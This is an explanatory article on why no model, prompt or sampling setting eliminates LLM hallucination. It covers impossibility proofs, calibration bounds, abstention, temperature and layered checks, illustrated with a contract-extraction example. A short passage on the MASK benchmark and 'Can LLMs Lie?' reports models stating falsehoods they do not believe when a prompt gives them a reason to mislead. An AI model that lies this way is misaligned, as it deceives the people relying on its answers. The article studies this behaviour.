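# Why no language-model configuration eliminates hallucination, and what layered checks and human review can achieve

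## Hallucination, configuration and layers of checking

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to answer questions, summarise documents and extract facts from records. The output is nearly always fluent, but some of it is false or has no support in the document the user supplied. Researchers call such statements hallucinations. No choice of model, prompt or setting has eliminated them across open-ended questions. Organisations that depend on the answers therefore limit what the model reads, fix the format of its output, check the answers by machine and have people review them.

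### From prompt to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it drew "all", the next probabilities are 0.77 for "the", 0.17 for "your" and 0.04 for "our". This repeats until the answer is complete. Each drawn token becomes part of the input for the next step, so a wrong one early on affects everything after it.

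A model answers a question by the same operation. Training text contains many questions followed by answers, so an answer is a likely continuation of a question. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" is in the text, it gives "Darwin" a high probability too. The prompt, which is everything the operator and the user give the model, changes only the text that the network receives. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, it doesn't change the network's weights, the numbers set during training.

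No step in this loop looks anything up. The model outputs "Charles Darwin" because that sequence is probable, and it would output a wrong name if that were more probable. Training doesn't add a check either. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that in pretraining, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, no statement is labeled true or false. The model fits its probabilities to examples of fluent language. Models rarely make mistakes in spelling or matching parentheses because these follow regular patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern from which a model could predict it.

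In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular models what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered with a statistical term, Claude with an investment fund and DeepSeek with a buying group, and all three were wrong. Each answer had a plausible form, but its details had no basis. Models are prone to the same error with contracts, because renewal clauses are worded similarly across agreements but the date in each is specific to that agreement.

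A model may carry some information about its own reliability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which a model's internal activations helped to predict whether its answers were accurate. This signal is useful, but it is an estimate that results from training and does not draw on a record of the facts.

Most deployed assistants can now use tools such as web search, document retrieval and code execution, so the model is only part of the system. In *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) treat tool use as normal and argue that it changes where verification is needed but doesn't remove the need for it. For example, a model can retrieve the right document and still misread it.

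### What counts as a hallucination

A hypothetical firm has many supplier contracts, and its staff ask a model 10,000 questions about them each month. Each answer consists of a value, such as a renewal date or a notice period, and a quoted clause to support it. If the system is right 99% of the time, it still gives 100 wrong answers a month, and any of them could cause the firm to miss a cancellation deadline.

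For a system like this, a hallucination is a plausible statement by the model that is false or unsupported by the source it was instructed to use. The definition has two parts because researchers have used the word in two ways. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the history. Machine translation researchers used the word for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. Later, when models began answering questions without a source document, researchers also used it for false statements about the world.

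An answer can be a hallucination under one of the two uses but not the other. Suppose the supplied passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and the model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. That reply is a hallucination by the summarisation standard, because it contradicts the source, but it is correct by the standard of general question answering.

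Liu and colleagues conclude that three things must be fixed before anyone can label an answer a hallucination: the reference that decides what is true, the part of that reference available to the model, and the rule for which source wins when two disagree. Each claim in an answer is then true, false or unknown. For the contract firm, the reference is the signed contract with its amendments, and the available part is whatever passages the system places in the prompt. A later amendment overrides the original text, and both override anything the model learned in training. Without this last rule, two careful reviewers could mark the same answer differently because one read the 2023 contract and the other read the 2025 amendment.

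Liu and colleagues count only false claims as hallucinations, not unknown ones. The firm needs a stricter standard that also counts unsupported values as errors, because a renewal date that nobody can find in the contract is of no use to the firm even if it later proves right.

### Against the text, against the world

An answer can contradict the supplied text without contradicting the outside world, or the reverse. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for hallucination, gives a hypothetical example of each. In the first, a document claims that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. Asked where they took place according to the document, a model answers Paris, which is true but contradicts the document. In the second, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the most recent Summer Games. This answer was out of date by late 2024 but agreed with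 the training data.

Bang and colleagues would class the Tokyo answer as a failure of factuality rather than a hallucination. They want separate benchmarks for the two because the remedies differ. Declining to answer when unsure keeps a model from inventing things but adds no facts, whereas retrieval supplies new ones. They are right about the remedies, but it makes little sense for an operator to leave outdated answers out of the error count, because those answers also mislead people who act on them.

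In the contract system, this difference determines which errors a check can find. If the supplied clause gives 31 March and the answer gives 30 June, anyone holding the clause can see the mistake. But if the parties replaced that contract last year and the answer repeats its date of 31 March, comparing the answer with the supplied text won't expose the error, and someone has to notice that the contract is out of date.

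Language models can also contradict the text they are given even when it is short. Kalai and colleagues report that in ten separate trials in 2025, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

The usual technical terms for this pair are intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. Intrinsic generally means a conflict with the input, but authors have used extrinsic to mean "impossible to verify from the source", "inconsistent with the training data" or "contrary to the training data or external reality". *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures. A published hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

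### Lies and broken formats

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying as making a statement that differs from what one believes, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true, so a false output is not necessarily a lie. Because it is disputed whether models have beliefs, they treat a model's consistent answers as its belief. They record what the model states when a prompt gives it a reason to mislead, then ask about the same point in three neutral questions and two indirect yes-or-no questions. If the answers are consistent and the original statement differs from them, the statement counts as a lie. Of the early 2025 models whose results they show, none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but no more honest.

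*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) makes a similar distinction between hallucination and lying. It defines hallucination as the chance of a false answer to a plain question, and lying as the chance of a false answer when the model has an incentive or an instruction to deceive. Someone checking answers about a contract can catch a wrong date of either kind by comparing it with the clause, but the cause matters when deciding how to fix the error. A better document will not help if the model would have given the right date to a neutral question but the prompt pushed it towards a convenient one.

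Guessing falls between the two. The model is unsure but answers confidently because training or prompting has rewarded that. Liu and colleagues classify guesses as incentive errors and reserve the word "hallucination" for a wrong picture of the world, while Kalai and colleagues make guessing central to their account of hallucination. They disagree mostly about the cause. Under the definition used for the contract system, a wrong guess at a renewal date is a hallucination whatever caused it.

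Malformed output is easier to catch, because ordinary code can reject anything that breaks the form the receiving software expects, such as a missing bracket or a sentence in the date field. But if the output gives 30 June in the correct format where the contract has 31 March, it passes every test of form. Sharpton and colleagues warn that a value can be valid under the schema (the machine-readable description of the fields and data types an output must have) and still be made up.

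### Sorting errors by what exposes them

Taxonomies of hallucination tend to sort errors by how they look or where they arise. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists incorrect facts, fabricated entities, conflicts with the context, logical errors, outdated information and many others. But someone building checks has to know what a checker would need in order to notice each error.

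| Error | Example from the contract system | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The answer quotes clause 19.4 of a contract that ends at clause 17 | A lookup in the contract |
| Real source misdescribed | The answer quotes clause 12 word for word and presents it as a right to cancel, when it only allows a price review | A reader, human or machine, who compares the clause with the claim |
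| Wrong value | The quoted clause sets 90 days' notice; the answer gives 60 | A comparison of the value with the clause |
| Faulty inference | A 24-month term starts on 1 April 2025; the answer gives 1 April 2026 as the renewal date | The right inputs and a recalculation |
| Omission | The answer reports a 3% cap on price rises and leaves out the exception for energy costs in a schedule | A search of the whole contract for what is missing |

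The errors in these rows take vastly different amounts of work to detect. A database query catches the invented clause but not the misdescribed one, because clause 12 exists and the quotation is exact. Sharpton and colleagues describe the same two errors in scientific work, where a model may cite a paper that does not exist or attribute to a real paper findings that it never reported. Checking that the paper exists catches only the first error.

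Omissions are the hardest errors to catch, since every word in the answer may be accurate. A method that tests an answer claim by claim has no claim to test for the information left out. An omission counts as a hallucination when it makes the answer as a whole false. For example, "prices can rise by at most 3%" is false if the contract makes an exception for energy. To catch this, the checker has to read parts of the contract that the answer doesn't mention.

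### Configuration and the four layers

An operator's configuration is everything the operator sets before generation starts: the model, any fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), the prompt, the reasoning effort (roughly, how much working the model does before it answers) and the sampling settings. The best-known sampling setting, temperature, controls how random the choice of the next token is. Changing the configuration changes the token probabilities or how the program draws from them, but it does not add a step that checks the output against the contract. There are also mathematical proofs that some kinds of error will remain whatever model is used.

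Around the configuration an operator can place four layers:

- narrow sources, so that the model's input contains only the relevant contract and its amendments;
- a strict output format, with a field for the value and a field for the quoted clause;
- automated checks on the finished answer, by ordinary code or by another model;
- human review of some or all of the answers.

Narrow sources and a strict format act on generation. Automated checks and human review act on its result.

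A prompt can ask for much of what a layer enforces, so the boundary between configuration and layers needs some care. An instruction in the prompt to use only the supplied contract is part of the configuration. The software that selects this contract and keeps other suppliers' contracts out of the input is a layer. Similarly, the prompt can request a certain format, or software can enforce it by blocking, at each generation step, every token that would break it. According to Sharpton and colleagues, a request makes malformed output less likely, and enforcement makes it substantially rarer, though deviations still occur.

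*Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), divides the field differently, into prevention, which changes training data and training methods; detection; and mitigation, which repairs an output after the fact. That division suits a developer, but a firm that rents its model can't change the original training. For such a firm, it is more useful to separate measures that act before the model produces an answer from those that act afterward.

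Before the model finishes its answer, a layer can make right answers more common but cannot inspect the result. Afterwards, a check can pass the answer, reject it or send it back for another attempt. Rejection produces an abstention, such as "not stated in the contract", or a task for an employee, but not the correct renewal date. Engineers call a stack of imperfect layers defence in depth, and its value depends on one layer stopping errors that another lets through.

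For each of its 10,000 questions, the firm therefore releases a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer. If it releases 9,000 answers and 45 are wrong, its coverage is 90% and its residual error rate, the share of released answers that are wrong after all checks, is 0.5%. Either figure alone is easy to improve, since a system could avoid releasing errors by rejecting every answer, or reach 100% coverage by checking nothing.

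## What the proofs of unavoidable hallucination show

Since 2024, researchers have published several proofs that language models must hallucinate. Some come from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute, and others from statistics. The proofs use different definitions of an error, and the main difference is whether "I don't know" counts as one. Whether a proof applies to a system that may decline to answer, such as the contract firm's, depends on the proof's definition.

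### A truth built to contradict every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a function that takes in text and returns text after a finite time, regardless of architecture, training method or prompt. The paper also assumes a truth function that gives exactly one correct output for every possible input. It defines a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of training, there is at least one input for which the model's output differs from the correct one.

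The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a table of every model's answer to every possible question, counting each stage of training as a separate model. The correct answer to question 0 is then defined to differ from model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 from model 1's answer, and so on down the diagonal. If the answers are numbers, adding one to each diagonal entry is enough.

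| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **30** | 60 | 90 |
| Model 1 | 30 | **60** | 60 |
| Model 2 | 90 | 60 | **90** |
| Truth | 31 | 61 | 91 |

Every model on the list is wrong about at least one question. The truth function is also computable, because a program can find any entry in the bottom row by running the relevant model and adding one to its output.

A single error per model would hardly matter, so Xu and colleagues strengthen the construction. For each question n, they choose a truth that differs from the answers of models 0 to n. The truth for question 2 must differ from the answers of models 0, 1 and 2, and 91 does. Model 0 is now wrong about every question, and model 500 about every question from question 500 onwards, so each model errs on infinitely many questions.

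The argument requires a list of models that a program can produce. Such a list exists for all models whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, and Xu and colleagues place every current language model in that group. But no program can list all the functions that always return an answer. If one could, the diagonal truth function would be on the list and would have to differ from itself. The proof for the general case therefore takes one model at a time and builds a truth function that the model fails to match.

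This proof is valid, but it defines the correct answers so that they differ from the models' answers. The correct reading of a supplier contract isn't defined that way. Xu and colleagues connect the theorem to real tasks through problems that take too long to compute. For example, a complete list of the strings of length *n* over a two-letter alphabet has 2ⁿ entries, over a million when *n* is 20, so a model with a polynomial time limit must fail once *n* is large enough. Reading a notice period from a clause takes far less computation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't explain errors on problems that a model can compute.

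They also exempt systems that receive information about the truth from outside, through a search engine or a database. This exemption holds only if the outside source changes with the truth, so that redefining the correct answer also changes what the system reads. A model joined to a fixed database is still one computable function, so the diagonal construction works against it too. The signed contract is a source that does change with the truth, because the correct renewal date is whatever the contract states.

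Bowen Xu, who did not co-write the 2024 paper, raises three objections to it in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025). Real inputs and outputs have limited length, so there are finitely many and a model could in principle memorise them all. The answer to most questions can be worded in more than one acceptable way. And the 2024 definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the truth function gives something else, though few people would call it one. Xu and colleagues (2024) address the last point in their discussion, agreeing that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that a model that answers even one question outside its training data will be wrong in some possible world. That is true, but it does not show whether the model will be wrong about the firm's own contracts, which is what the firm needs to know.

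### Infinitely many errors, almost no probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal result and strengthen it. They allow each question a set of acceptable answers and show that a single assignment of such sets, which need not be computable, makes every computable model fail on infinitely many inputs. But they reject the practical conclusion, because the number of inputs on which a model fails is a different quantity from the probability that a user submits one of them.

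Suppose users ask question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, question 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question from 21 onwards fails on infinitely many questions, but users ask one of them less than once in a million queries.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that a training procedure can always reach this situation. Given enough good training data, the procedure meets any chosen target, such as an error rate below 1%, with as high a probability as one likes, whatever the correct answers are and however often users ask each question. The procedure in the proof only memorises. It stores every training question with its answer, returns that answer when asked the same question, and otherwise returns an empty string. This works because very long questions are rare and there are only finitely many short ones, so a large enough training set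 contains nearly all the short questions that people ask.

For an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, and questions of up to 20 characters, the formula requires more than 10³⁰ training examples, far more than anyone could collect. Without assumptions about how language works, no other method does much better in the worst case. The paper doesn't present this as an estimate for real models, which can exploit regularities that the theorem ignores. The proof also requires that every training answer be acceptable and that the training questions come from the same distribution as later ones. A firm that signs contracts with new suppliers doesn't meet the second requirement, because its questions change.

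So the reply shows that infinitely many errors need not mean frequent errors, but it doesn't show that the error rate is low. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that if hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not computability. That seems right, though it may not help an operator much if they can change neither.

### Generating valid statements and recognising them

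To derive a rate, one has to specify what the model could have learned about each answer. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, do this for arbitrary facts, which follow from no rule or pattern, such as those in a post about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, as a forecaster's do when it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance. In their analysis, even if the training data contain no errors, a calibrated model generates false statements of this type at a rate close to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the data. If half of all lunch posts appear exactly once, about half of the lunch posts the model generates will be false.

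Kalai and colleagues later derived a more general result from a link between generating statements and classifying them. Their classification task is to decide whether a statement is valid. Half of the test statements are valid ones from the training distribution, and the other half are random picks from the set E of plausible errors. Any language model can serve as the classifier: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and reject it otherwise. The theorem is:

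err ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration.

The classifier can fail in two ways, and both lead to generated errors. If it accepts a false statement, that statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If it rejects valid statements, the model must have given each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, and all of them together at most |V|/|E|. A calibrated model must place as much probability below the 1/|E| threshold as the training distribution does. Any of that probability not assigned to valid statements goes to false ones.

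For example, if a birthday is absent from the training data, the model assigns each of 365 days a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half the test. With one valid answer and δ = 0, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 0.9973. A uniform guess is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 0.9973.

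Anyone with access to the training data can estimate δ by comparing the share of training statements to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold with the share of its own outputs above it. Pretraining tends to make the two shares equal. If they differed, scaling the probabilities of all statements above the threshold up or down would fit the data better, so training would not yet have reached a local optimum. Later training can undo this. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

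### The singleton rate

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues replace the misclassification rate with the singleton rate, which can be counted. They assume that each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of all the others, and that some training examples contain "I don't know" instead. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number N of training examples. It is a version of Alan Turing's estimator, which uses the share of things seen once in a sample to approximate the chance that the next thing will be new.

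On a new question, no learning algorithm can separate the right answer from the wrong ones. In the supplement to their paper, Kalai and colleagues prove this with a simple device. Training never touched the answer, so one may suppose that the random draw of the answer takes place only after training has ended. The classifier is then at chance on every unseen question. With a probability of at least 99%, it follows that:

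err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The 2 in the second term is the number of valid responses to a question, the right answer and "I don't know", and min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The third term allows for chance in the training sample, and the 35 comes from the 99% requirement.

Each birthday question has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the singleton rate is 0.20, the bound depends on the size of the training set as follows.

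| Training examples about birthdays | Third term | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | below zero, so uninformative |
| 1,000,000 | 0.118 | 0.077 − δ |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.19 − δ |

The figure for a million examples is smaller because a smaller sample gives a less certain estimate of how much is missing, which weakens the guarantee. It doesn't mean that a model with less data makes fewer mistakes. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is nearly the best possible. They describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate, for a billion examples and the same singleton rate, is at most about 0.20.

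That algorithm memorises every answer it has seen, including those it saw only once, so it is wrong only about people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data. The number of facts seen only once matters because it indicates how many facts are missing from the data.

A low singleton rate or a high δ can make the bound uninformative. Country capitals appear often in training data, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. If later training raises δ to 0.15, the bound for a billion examples falls from 0.19 to 0.04. Kalai and colleagues accept that a model that has learned not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this technical sense.

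A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Titles of books and articles recur across publication lists and personal pages, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the models are poor at storing such facts. Their clearest example of a poor model is the trigram model, common in the 1980s, which predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same words with "He", it uses only "out of", so it makes the same prediction whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. It is wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

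The singleton bound mostly does not apply to contract questions. If the relevant clause is in the prompt, the input determines the renewal date, so the date is not an arbitrary fact. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why models must contradict a source document in the prompt, since a check against the document could filter out such errors. Models still make these errors, but the bound does not explain them.

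### Statements outside the training data

The result depends on calibration, but Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that, within Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model can't avoid hallucination just by being badly calibrated. By their definition, a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements that its training data don't contain. Every training statement in the framework is true, so a model that hallucinates must be innovating. The converse, which is harder to prove, is that a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates.

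The proof of that direction is short. Let K be the largest number of facts that the world could contain and |U| the number of possible statements absent from the training data. Assume that facts are sparse, meaning that K is much smaller than |U|, and that the data give no reason to think one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. Then any unseen statement to which the model gives some probability is true with a probability of at most K/|U|, and so false with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|.

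Das and Srivastava also put a lower bound on the hallucination rate. If there are a million facts and a billion unseen statements, K/|U| is 0.001, and their inequality implies, with 95% confidence, that at least 98% of the probability a model places on unseen statements belongs to false ones. This bound does not depend on the size of the training set. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound had an error term that grew with the training set and eventually made the bound uninformative, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava's result shows that more data alone cannot do so in a model that continues to innovate.

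One test of the idea used word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. People and four language models judged whether each generated text could pass as a review. The share of texts that failed closely tracked the share that were new. This is thin evidence about factual errors, because the judges assessed whether the text looked like a review, not whether it was true.

The proof depends on the assumption that nothing distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for arithmetic. The training data may never contain "14159 + 26535 = 40694", an example from Bowen Xu, but a model that has learned addition can tell it from a false sum. The assumption is also wrong for a contract's renewal date when the model has been given the relevant clause. Das and Srivastava's framework leaves out prompts. They also suggest that feedback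 on outputs may reduce hallucination even in a model that innovates.

### A database that never hallucinates

Hallucination is not inevitable for every system. OpenAI's 2025 paper "Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a counterexample, a program with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers. It answers "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" from the database and "3+8" with the calculator, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. As long as the database entries are right, it never states a falsehood. The paper concludes that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining.

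None of the theorems contradicts this. By Xu and colleagues' definition, the program hallucinates constantly, but only because they count "I don't know" as a wrong output. Under the statistical bound, its error rate of zero implies that δ is large. The database half never innovates, so it meets the condition Das and Srivastava identify. The calculator half does innovate, since it produces sums that nobody stored, but it is always right because their assumption about unseen statements doesn't hold for arithmetic.

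A lookup table with a calculator is arguably not a language model, and nobody would want it as an assistant, but its defect is that it answers so little, not that it hallucinates. In its summary of the paper, OpenAI says that models need not hallucinate, because they can abstain, but that their accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. To avoid hallucination in practice, a model must also abstain on the right questions, and instructions such as a confidence threshold in the prompt only partly solve that problem.

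### What abstention costs

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, asks how much a system can answer if it may abstain but must never be wrong. The system answers yes-or-no questions with "yes", "no" or "abstain", and only a wrong "yes" or "no" counts as a hallucination. A system that always abstains never hallucinates, so the interesting quantity is coverage, meaning how much the system answers.

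In standard arithmetic with addition and multiplication, some statements can be proved from the axioms, some can be refuted, and others can be neither proved nor refuted. Logicians have known since the 1950s that no program can always finish, answer "yes" to every provable statement and answer "no" to every refutable one. A program that always finishes and is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that the axioms settle. It must abstain on infinitely many of them, because a programmer could add a finite number of missing answers by hand and produce the impossible program.

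If the program searches for a proof and a refutation at the same time, it will eventually settle every statement that has one or the other. On the remaining statements it runs forever, and someone waiting for a result can't tell a slow search from an endless one. A time limit ends the wait, but it also makes the program abstain on some questions it could have answered with more time.

Imamura claims to give a clearer account of what abstention achieves, not a new theorem of logic. A system that must answer every question in such a domain will sometimes be wrong. If it may abstain, it can avoid every wrong answer, but only by leaving some questions that have answers unanswered.

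The limit doesn't apply to every task. Arithmetic with addition alone is decidable, so some algorithm answers every question about it correctly. Xu and colleagues still list it among the tasks on which models are prone to hallucinate, because the algorithm's running time grows so fast. Full coverage is therefore possible in principle, but not within any realistic time limit. Imamura also notes that the existence of an algorithm is not evidence that a deployed model follows it.

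The theorem is no obstacle for the contract firm, because the firm has a finite number of contracts, each with a finite number of stated dates and notice periods, and a table could in principle hold them all. If the system withholds 1,000 of its 10,000 answers, the cause is unclear drafting, missing documents or a cautious check, and better engineering may recover some of those answers.

### Excess confidence and the open world

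*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) models the inner workings of a language model as an auction in which components with partial knowledge compete to shape the answer. If those components compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining them can have four properties at once: it represents their knowledge truthfully, adds no confidence beyond what they supplied, keeps every relevant component involved and gives the best available answer. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current models, the excess confidence can be measured as a gap between the combined output and the components' separate contributions.

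The result is weaker than the title suggests. Karpowicz defines hallucination as excess confidence and states that the theorem doesn't prove any output false, since a correct answer can also be overconfident. The size of the gap also depends on how one divides the model into components. The part about support is more useful for someone building checks. Given a body of evidence accepted from outside the model, one can test whether an answer goes beyond what the evidence implies, and Karpowicz proves that a program can run this test under certain conditions. An answer that passes can still be false, as the example of the replaced contract showed.

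Bowen Xu's own argument for inevitability is informal. It separates false memorisation, in which a model contradicts its training data, from false generalisation, in which it extends a pattern to a case where the pattern fails. More training can in principle correct false memorisation, but false generalisation is unavoidable if the future may differ from the past, as it did for Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expected food every morning until the day it was slaughtered. A separate model trained to detect errors would face the same difficulty, which matters for systems that chain several checks together.

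The argument is not backed by a theorem and gives no hallucination rate, but it identifies an assumption that Suzuki and colleagues rely on, that future questions will resemble the training data. That assumption could fail overnight if a supplier started using "evergreen term" for a contract with automatic renewal. But the conclusion applies to systems that must generalise to everything. A system can instead refuse unfamiliar wording, though it will then answer fewer questions.

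### The claim that survives

Two results hold despite the objections. In a domain as rich as arithmetic, any program that always finishes and is never wrong must leave some answerable questions unanswered. And a model that has only learned to match its training text will state falsehoods about patternless facts at a rate close to or above the singleton rate. Neither result makes hallucination inevitable for a system that covers a limited set of questions and may abstain.

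Neither gives an error rate for such a system. Diagonalisation shows that errors exist somewhere among infinitely many inputs, which is compatible with one wrong contract answer in ten years or a thousand a month. The singleton bound gives a number, but only for a pretrained model answering questions distributed like its training data, and calculating it requires access to those data to measure δ. Developers of commercial models rarely release their training data. The bound also doesn't cover a model that has had later training and reads dates from a supplied clause. If 45 of the firm's 9,000 released answers are wrong this month, none of these theorems predicted that figure or prevents it from falling to zero, or from rising to 450 when a large supplier rewrites its standard contract.

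## What changing the model, prompt and sampling settings does

The theorems don't determine the error rate of a system like the contract firm's, so the operator has to test what each setting does. People usually try changing the configuration first, because adjusting a setting or rewording a prompt takes almost no effort. Some changes reduce errors, but none reliably corrects a wrong answer to which the model assigns a high probability.

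### Temperature and seed

Temperature rescales the model's probabilities before the program draws a token. If the model gives option i a probability pᵢ, then at temperature T the program draws that option with probability:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values favour tokens that were already likely, and higher values make the probabilities more even. The formula is undefined at 0, so software takes the most probable token instead.

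Suppose the right renewal date is 31 March, and a model gives 30 June a probability of 0.5, 31 March 0.3 and 30 September 0.2. (Real dates take several tokens, but one is enough to show the effect.) At a temperature of 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the probabilities become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The lower temperature has reduced the chance of the right date from 30% to 24%. At temperature 0 the program always picks 30 June.

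If the model had instead given the right date a probability of 0.5, and the wrong ones 0.3 and 0.2, the same change would have helped.

| Temperature | Chance of the right date if the model gives it 0.3 | Chance if the model gives it 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

A low temperature removes errors that come from an unlucky draw, but when the model's most probable option is wrong, it makes the model choose that option consistently. It suits extracting dates from contracts, as long as the model usually favours the right date. Settings vary in practice. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company tests models at temperature 0 if they answer directly and at 0.6 if they reason first, unless the developer recommends another value.

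The seed is the number that starts the program's random-number generator. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the program makes the same draws. A different seed produces different draws, but they are no more likely to be right. Even with the same seed and other settings, a hosted model may occasionally give a different answer, because rounding differences on the server can change which word is picked when the choice is close.

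Repeatable answers make it easier to test a system or reconstruct how it produced a particular answer, but they can be wrong every time. They can also hide the model's uncertainty. At temperature 0, all ten draws would give 30 June. At temperature 1, ten draws would give, on average, five answers of 30 June, three of 31 March and two of 30 September, which would show a reader that the model was uncertain.

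### Errors that survive resampling

Sampling several answers exposes an error only if the model spreads its probability over more than one answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with the versions their developers had tuned to follow instructions. The models were from the Mistral, Qwen and LLaMA families and had 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered 22,267 factual questions from memory at temperature 0. The paper measured confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, and counted a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.95 or more as a confident error.

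The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, and the tuned models between 560 and 2,061. Within the five pairs, the increase was between 10-fold and 35-fold, partly because tuned models are confident more often, including when they are right. Of the answers at or above the 0.95 line, 3% to 4% were wrong in the base models and 11% to 26% in the tuned models.

Huang and colleagues then drew ten new answers at temperature 0.7 for every question that had produced a confident error. In the tuned models, 68.4% of these errors recurred as the same wrong name. Methods that look for disagreement among answers miss such repeated errors. One of these methods, semantic entropy, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how much the meanings vary. Its performance is usually reported as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly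 chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy scored 0.78 on the base models and 0.51 on the tuned ones.

Measurements inside the network suggest why resampling achieves so little. In a 32-layer model, the gap between the raw scores of the top candidate and the runner-up stays within 0.3 points for about the first 26 layers, then passes 4 points within three layers. A 4-point gap makes the top candidate about 55 times as likely as the runner-up at temperature 1, and still about seven times as likely at temperature 2. The gap grows in the same way for right and wrong answers. In more than 35% of the confident errors, the right name ranked below fiftieth, so resampling had almost no chance of producing it.

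These are small open models, and the exact multiples aren't very reliable. Base Qwen3-8B makes 50 confident errors in one of the paper's experiments and 92 in another. The direction of the effect matches OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. Developers of the leading commercial models don't release the untuned versions, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on them. The best evidence on frontier models comes from a benchmark that counts wrong guesses instead of measuring token probabilities.

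### Prompt wording and self-correction

A better prompt can remove errors that come from misunderstanding the question. "When does the contract end?" might refer to the last day of the current term or the last day for giving notice, and the prompt can specify which date is meant. It can also allow "not stated in the contract" as an answer, so that the model has an alternative to inventing a date.

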